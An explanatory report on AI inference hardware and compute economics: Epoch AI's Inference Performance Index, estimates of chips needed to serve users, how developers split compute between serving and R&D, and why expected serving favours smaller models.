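Some providers use a different group of chips for each stage. DeepSeek processes prompts on one group, in large batches, and writes answers on another of a different size. This keeps a long prompt from delaying other users' answers, but the cache has to move between the groups.

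Chip designers now plan for these large groups. OpenAI's own chip for running models, Jalapeño, is connected locally in groups of 128. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) gives the combined memory bandwidth of one group as more than 1,000 TB/s, compared with 576 TB/s for a GB300 rack. The 128 chips could therefore read a trillion-parameter model in FP4 over 2,000 times per second, but actual speeds are far lower.

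### The Inference Performance Index

Peak FLOP/s is a poor measure of a chip for running models, since memory and links between chips often determine how many users it can serve. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, November 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which compares chips by memory and communication as well as arithmetic. According to a Russian news report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), the index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once in agent work, where each request has 262,000 tokens already in the cache and adds about 1,000 new ones.

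On this measure, a GB300 is equivalent to eight H200s. No single specification accounts for this, since the GB300 has only about 2.5 times the peak FP8 speed of an H200, about twice the memory and 1.7 times the bandwidth. With Kimi K2.6, for example, each 262,000-token conversation takes 9.2 GB of cache. A server with eight H200s has 1,128 GB of memory, and after storing the 500 GB model it has room for 68 conversations, or 8.5 per chip. A GB300 rack has room for about 2,200, or 30 per chip. The larger memory and larger group of chips thus give a factor of 3.6. The GB300's faster links and its support for 4-bit arithmetic, which the H200 lacks, probably account for much of the rest.

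By contrast, the index rates a chip from NVIDIA's next generation, Rubin, at about 2.2 times a GB300, although its peak FP8 FLOP/s is 3.5 times as high. Rubin has 2.4 times the bandwidth but no more memory, so a buyer who looked only at FLOP/s would overestimate the improvement.

The index describes what the hardware should be able to do, but leaves out how mature the software is and how efficiently a particular model runs. When Epoch AI checked it against Kimi K3, the GB300's actual throughput was about half the calculated figure. Software can change results by much more. Wing reports that AMD's MI355X went from 192 to 3,660 tokens per second on the model Qwen3.5 between February and May 2026, after three changes to an open-source program.

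NVIDIA reports a larger ratio than Epoch AI does. It says a GB300 rack can serve up to 20 times as many programming agents per megawatt as H200s when running DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A GB300 draws more power than an H200, so the ratio per chip would be higher still. But the 20-fold figure is the manufacturer's best result, at one required response speed and with requests averaging about 27,000 tokens.

The choice of measure also affects estimates of how fast the world's supply of AI computing capacity is growing. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combined the index with chip sales data. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, the total capacity for agent work across all AI chips sold to date grew 4.6 times (90% range 4.2 to 5.1), while their peak 8-bit speed grew only 2.6 times. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, which include the GB200 and GB300, made up half of the peak speed but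 73% of the capacity for agent work. Epoch AI expects growth to slow, partly because the step from GB300 to Rubin is much smaller than the step from H200 to GB300.

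## The hardware needed to serve all users

Eight H100s can run one copy of Llama 3.1 405B, but a popular service runs thousands of copies at once. A developer trains a model once but needs additional compute for every token that users send or receive. With enough users, serving a model takes more compute than training it did, and can also take more chips.

### When serving overtakes training

Let S be the number of tokens a model processes for its users. Each one takes a forward pass, or 2N FLOP for N active parameters, while training on D tokens took 6ND. The two totals are equal when:

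2 × N × S = 6 × N × D, so S = 3 × D

Training a model takes about three times as much compute per token as serving it, regardless of the model's size. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the total compute used to serve it exceeds the training compute after about 47 trillion tokens.

The break-even point in chip-hours depends on the mix of prompts and answers, because chips process prompts much faster than they generate answers. Training Llama took 30.84 million H100-hours. In that time, the same chips could process about 108 trillion prompt tokens at 40% of their FP8 peak, but generate only about 9 trillion answer tokens if each eight-chip server handled 56 conversations of 8,000 tokens at a time, at the realistic memory speeds from the previous section.

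Google regularly publishes how many tokens it processes. In *I/O 2026*, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), put the total across its products at over 3.2 quadrillion (3.2 × 10¹⁵) a month. At that rate, Google processes 47 trillion tokens in about 11 hours. Its model APIs, which developers use to build the models into their own software, handle only part of the total. Search Engine Roundtable's *Alphabet Google Ad Revenue Up 10.5%* (2026) reports that the APIs reached nearly 32 billion tokens per minute in October, or about 46 trillion a day.

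These totals combine models of very different sizes, so the comparison with Llama is rough. If the average token passed through 10 billion active parameters, a month of serving would take 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. With 100 billion, it would take 6.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about the low end of the estimate for training GPT-6 Astra.

Google also does not define what it counts as a token processed. TechRadar's *Future generations of AI systems will continue to accelerate* (2026) contrasts Google's figure with the memory maker SanDisk's estimate of 150 quadrillion tokens worldwide in 2026. SanDisk counts tokens generated, but does not define the term either. If Google includes prompt tokens whose keys and values are already cached, many of its tokens take almost no arithmetic.

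A token count for a single model avoids the problem of combining models of different sizes. Gemini 4 Neon, which Google released on 18 November 2026, processed more than 100 trillion tokens through the APIs within two weeks, according to NDTV Profit's *Gemini Usage Hits All-Time High, Gemini 4 Neon Crosses 100 Trillion Tokens*. Serving 100 trillion tokens takes about as much compute as pretraining the same model on 33 trillion. If Google trained Neon on 50 trillion, serving compute would overtake pretraining compute after about three weeks at the same rate. Reinforcement learning would delay that point, as would cached tokens if the count includes them.

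### From tokens per day to chips

To work out how many chips a service needs, an analyst can start from the chip time for one request:

chips = requests per day × chip-seconds per request / 86,400 × peak factor / share of chips in use

The peak factor is demand in the busiest hour divided by average demand. The last term allows for chips that are idle even in that hour, because of failures, uneven load or a reserve for surges. Batch size affects the chip-seconds per request.

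Suppose a company serves Llama 3.1 405B on H100s and receives 100 million requests a day, each with a prompt of 7,500 tokens and an answer of 1,000. It processes 850 billion tokens a day, of which the model writes 100 billion. Each eight-chip server writes for 56 users at once and uses speculative decoding, which triples its writing speed. The calculation runs:

- reading the prompt: 7,500 tokens at 7,800 per second = 0.96 seconds
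- writing the answer: 1,000 tokens at 2,000 per second = 0.50 seconds
- chip time per request: 1.46 seconds × 8 chips = 11.7 chip-seconds
- average demand: 100 million × 11.7 / 86,400 = 13,500 chips
- busiest hour, at twice the average: 27,000 chips
- with a fifth of the chips idle: 27,000 / 0.8 = about 34,000 chips

This is twice as many H100s as Meta used to train the model. Serving the requests would use as many chip-hours in 95 days as the training run did, even without counting idle chips.

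The speed in this example is plausible. Each H100 generates 86 tokens per second on average, including the time it spends processing prompts. NVIDIA's benchmark result for the same model is 246 tokens per second on a B300, which has about 2.4 times the H100's memory bandwidth and a similar advantage in FP8 arithmetic. The peak factor and the share of idle chips are assumptions, and the table shows how much they affect the result.

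| Assumption changed | H100s needed |
|---|---|
| None | 34,000 |
| Demand constant all day | 17,000 |
| Half the chips idle in the busiest hour | 54,000 |
| 8 users per server at once instead of 56 | 80,000 |
| 90% of each prompt already in the cache | 14,000 |
| Answers of 10,000 tokens instead of 1,000 | 200,000 |

Smaller batches generate each user's text faster, at about 50 tokens per second instead of 36, but they more than double the number of chips needed. The row for cached prompts leaves out the extra memory needed to keep the caches between requests.

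Providers can also try to flatten demand. Anthropic changed its terms in 2026 to discourage heavy use at peak hours, according to *The AI Supply Crunch Is Here*. Developers that train their own models can also generate rollouts or run experiments on chips that users don't need at night.

### How developers divide their compute

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity five leading developers had for research, training and serving combined at the end of 2025. It measures capacity in H100-equivalents, counting each chip as its peak 8-bit speed divided by that of an H100.

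| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates the number of chips OpenAI uses from its electrical power. OpenAI disclosed that it used 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year had the same mix of types as NVIDIA's sales shortly before. It then divides the power by the amount each type needs, including power for the rest of the server and other equipment. As a check, Epoch AI also converted OpenAI's reported 2025 cloud spending of $16.3 billion to 1.64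 million H100-equivalents at market prices.

The figure for Anthropic is less certain, because its main source is a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity. OpenAI competes with Anthropic and may not be neutral, so Epoch AI allows for a larger error. For Google and Meta, the main uncertainty is how much of the parent company's capacity goes to the AI lab.

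H100-equivalents are a poor measure of serving capacity because they reflect only arithmetic speed. A GB200 counts as about 2.5 H100s, but on Epoch AI's own Inference Performance Index, the similar GB300 equals eight H200s. The table therefore probably understates how many users a company with many Blackwell chips can serve.

OpenAI used its compute about equally for serving and for research and development (R&D) in 2025, according to Epoch AI, while R&D had the larger share in 2024. Final training runs took only 9.6% of its R&D compute spending in 2024, by the Epoch AI estimate given earlier. If that share was the same in 2025, OpenAI's compute was divided roughly like this:

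- serving users: 50%
- experiments and other research: 45%
- final training runs: 5%

Serving would then have taken ten times as much compute as all the final training runs of that year.

Anthropic spent more on compute for R&D than for serving in 2025. Epoch AI draws on press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion that year on training its models, which it takes to mean all R&D compute. The reports also give a gross margin of 40% on revenue of $4.5 billion, which leaves $2.7 billion for serving, or about 40% of the $6.8 billion total. That total matches Anthropic's reported cloud spending, but both figures come from The Information.

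In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes that AI companies report how they allocate compute. It has published one measurement of its own, the share of its R&D compute that went to safety work. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that this share was 6% in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, while Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* gives a range of 6–12%, depending on the type of research. The measurement doesn't show how Anthropic splits its compute between serving and R&D.

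Company filings contain little information about the largest developers. NVIDIA reported in its annual filing that "one AI research and deployment company" had contributed a meaningful amount of its revenue by renting chips from cloud companies. Epoch AI thinks the company is very likely OpenAI, but the filing does not show what it used the chips for.

### Where the categories differ

The shares of compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use for serving are not fully comparable, because the two companies account differently for access to their models sold by cloud companies. Anthropic pays for the chips that run Claude on those services and counts all the revenue as its own. Before 2026, OpenAI booked only 20% of the revenue from Microsoft's version of its service and did not pay for the chips. Epoch AI follows each company's accounting, so its figures include serving through cloud companies for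 Anthropic and probably leave it out for OpenAI. For OpenAI, this serving could use as much compute as a quarter of the company's own fleet, and adding that much would raise serving from 50% to 60% of its total.

Some work could be classified as either R&D or serving users. Generating rollouts is the same operation as answering a user, but counts as R&D because it is part of training. Employees' use of a company's own models is harder to classify. Pichai said in May that Google's internal developer tools were processing more than 3 trillion tokens a day. Programmers can use such tools for research, such as building the next Gemini, or for other work, such as fixing a bug in Maps.

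The five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI accounted for 20–30%. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, but new chips take months to install, so between 12 and 16 million were probably running. The later estimates in the table add up to 6.1 million, which is 38% of 16 million but 51% of 12 million, so whether the share was below half depends on how quickly data centres installed their chips. The rest of the world's AI compute goes to uses such as smaller developers' models, open models, video generation and the systems that recommend posts and advertisements.

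### Reasoning, agents and tokens per request

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and the provider has to generate those tokens even if the user never sees them. The testing firm Artificial Analysis found that Gemini 2.5 Flash used about 17 times as many tokens as the previous version, as reported in The Decoder's *Google processed nearly one quadrillion tokens in June, doubling May's total*. A company's token count can therefore rise much faster than its number of users, so The Decoder treats Google's totals more as a measure of computing effort than of real use.

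Long answers are especially demanding because they take up more cache as well as more time to write. In the example above, answers ten times as long raise the average length of a conversation from 8,000 to 12,500 tokens, so each server has room for 36 users instead of 56. Writing one answer then takes nearly 16 times as much server time. The whole service needs only six times as many chips, because the time for reading prompts stays the same.

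Agents add tokens in another way, because they resend their whole history at each step. Suppose an agent starts with 8,000 tokens and each step adds 1,000. Over 50 steps, the model receives:

50 × 8,000 + 1,000 × (0 + 1 + … + 49) = 1.6 million tokens

Only 57,000 of the 1.6 million tokens are new, and the other 96% can come from the cache. A provider that counts all 1.6 million as processed will report a large token total for fairly little computation.

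Demand appears to be growing faster than capacity. Google's monthly token total rose almost sevenfold in the year to May 2026, while Li estimated that the world's capacity for agent work grew 4.6-fold over about the same period. Epoch AI also found token demand growing much faster than supply. In the *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) said that Google remained short of capacity even as its APIs went from processing 16 billion tokens per minute to 22 billion in one quarter.

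### Why expected use favours smaller models

The compute needed to serve a model grows with its size, just as training compute does. Lennart Heim, a compute specialist who co-founded Epoch AI, calls this underreported in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. A developer who expects to serve S tokens over a model's lifetime can include them in the total from the start:

total compute = 6 × N × D + 2 × N × S

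A smaller model lowers the cost of every token served, but it needs more training text to perform equally well. Hoffmann and colleagues, whose work on dividing compute between size and text came up earlier, described a model's prediction error with a formula of this kind:

error = E + A / Nᵃ + B / Dᵇ

E is the error that no amount of training removes. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training text grow. If, to simplify, we set both exponents to 1/3, roughly the values the team found (0.34 and 0.28), the error for a given amount of training compute is lowest when those two terms are equal.

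Starting from that point, halving the model's size multiplies its term by 2^(1/3) = 1.26. To keep the error the same, the term for text must fall to 0.74 of its old value, which takes 1/0.74³ = 2.47 times as many tokens. Training compute rises by 23%, because the model is half as large but trains on 2.47 times as many tokens.

The table applies this to a dense model with 400 billion parameters and 16 trillion training tokens, close to Llama 3.1 405B. All three versions have the same prediction error.

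| Parameters | Training tokens | Training (FLOP) | Training plus 100 trillion tokens served | Training plus 1,000 trillion tokens served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 billion | 16 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 8.4 × 10²⁶ |
| 200 billion | 39 trillion | 4.7 × 10²⁵ | 8.7 × 10²⁵ | 4.5 × 10²⁶ |
| 100 billion | 228 trillion | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | 3.4 × 10²⁶ |

The 200-billion version takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP more to train and saves 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP on each token served. The savings equal the extra training compute after 22 trillion tokens, which is half a day of traffic on Google's APIs. The 100-billion version uses less total compute than the 200-billion version only after about 450 trillion tokens. It would also need several times more training text than any developer mentioned so far has reported using, and a model learns less from the same text each time it is repeated. The exact numbers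 depend heavily on the exponents, but each further halving of model size adds more training compute than the one before.

Developers train small models for far longer than would be optimal if only training compute mattered. Meta used about 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3 8B, nearly 1,900 per parameter, compared with about 40 per parameter for the 405B model. Reinforcement learning also takes less compute with a small model, since each rollout token requires fewer operations. Outsiders therefore cannot infer from a model's low price or small size that it took little compute to train.

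### Colossus 1 and the different needs of training and serving

A training run needs its chips to work in sync, while separate copies of a finished model can answer users independently. Hardware that is poor for training may therefore still be good for serving users. SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis is an example. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the whole site, and it uses the chips to serve Claude Pro and Max subscribers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to use SpaceX's Colossus 1 supercomputer for inference* (2026).

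Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* gives the site's mix of chips, described earlier, as the reason it was a bad place to train Grok. In a synchronised run, the 30,000 GB200s have to wait for the slower chips, so the site's 230,000 chips perform like 230,000 H100s. But if each server runs its own copy of a model, the faster servers answer more requests. Counting each GB200 as 2.53 H100s, the site is then equivalent to 276,000 H100s, the same as the total in Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*.

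By this calculation, the mix of chips would waste at most 17% of the site's arithmetic speed in training. Baxtel notes that The Information reported utilization of around 11% for xAI, compared with roughly 40% at its competitors. A 17% loss would only lower 40% to 33%, so if the 11% figure is right, software, networks or failures must have caused most of the gap.

Elon Musk gave a simpler reason for the rental, which was that SpaceXAI had already moved its training to Colossus 2 (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*). Both explanations could be true, since a company with a newer and more uniform site would naturally train there and find another use for the old one.

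Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic is paying up to $15 billion a year to use Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, more than twice what it spent on all its cloud compute in 2025. If the whole amount were for Colossus 1, it would come to about $6 per H100-equivalent per hour. The true rate is lower because the deal includes other chips, but Epoch AI suspects that Anthropic is paying a large premium.

In May, Pichai described Google's eighth generation of TPUs as the first with separate, specialised designs for training and for running models. The TPU 8t is for large-scale pretraining and has nearly three times the raw computing power of the previous generation. Google's software can spread one training job over more than a million of them at several sites. The TPU 8i is for running finished models, and Google designed it mainly to respond quickly.
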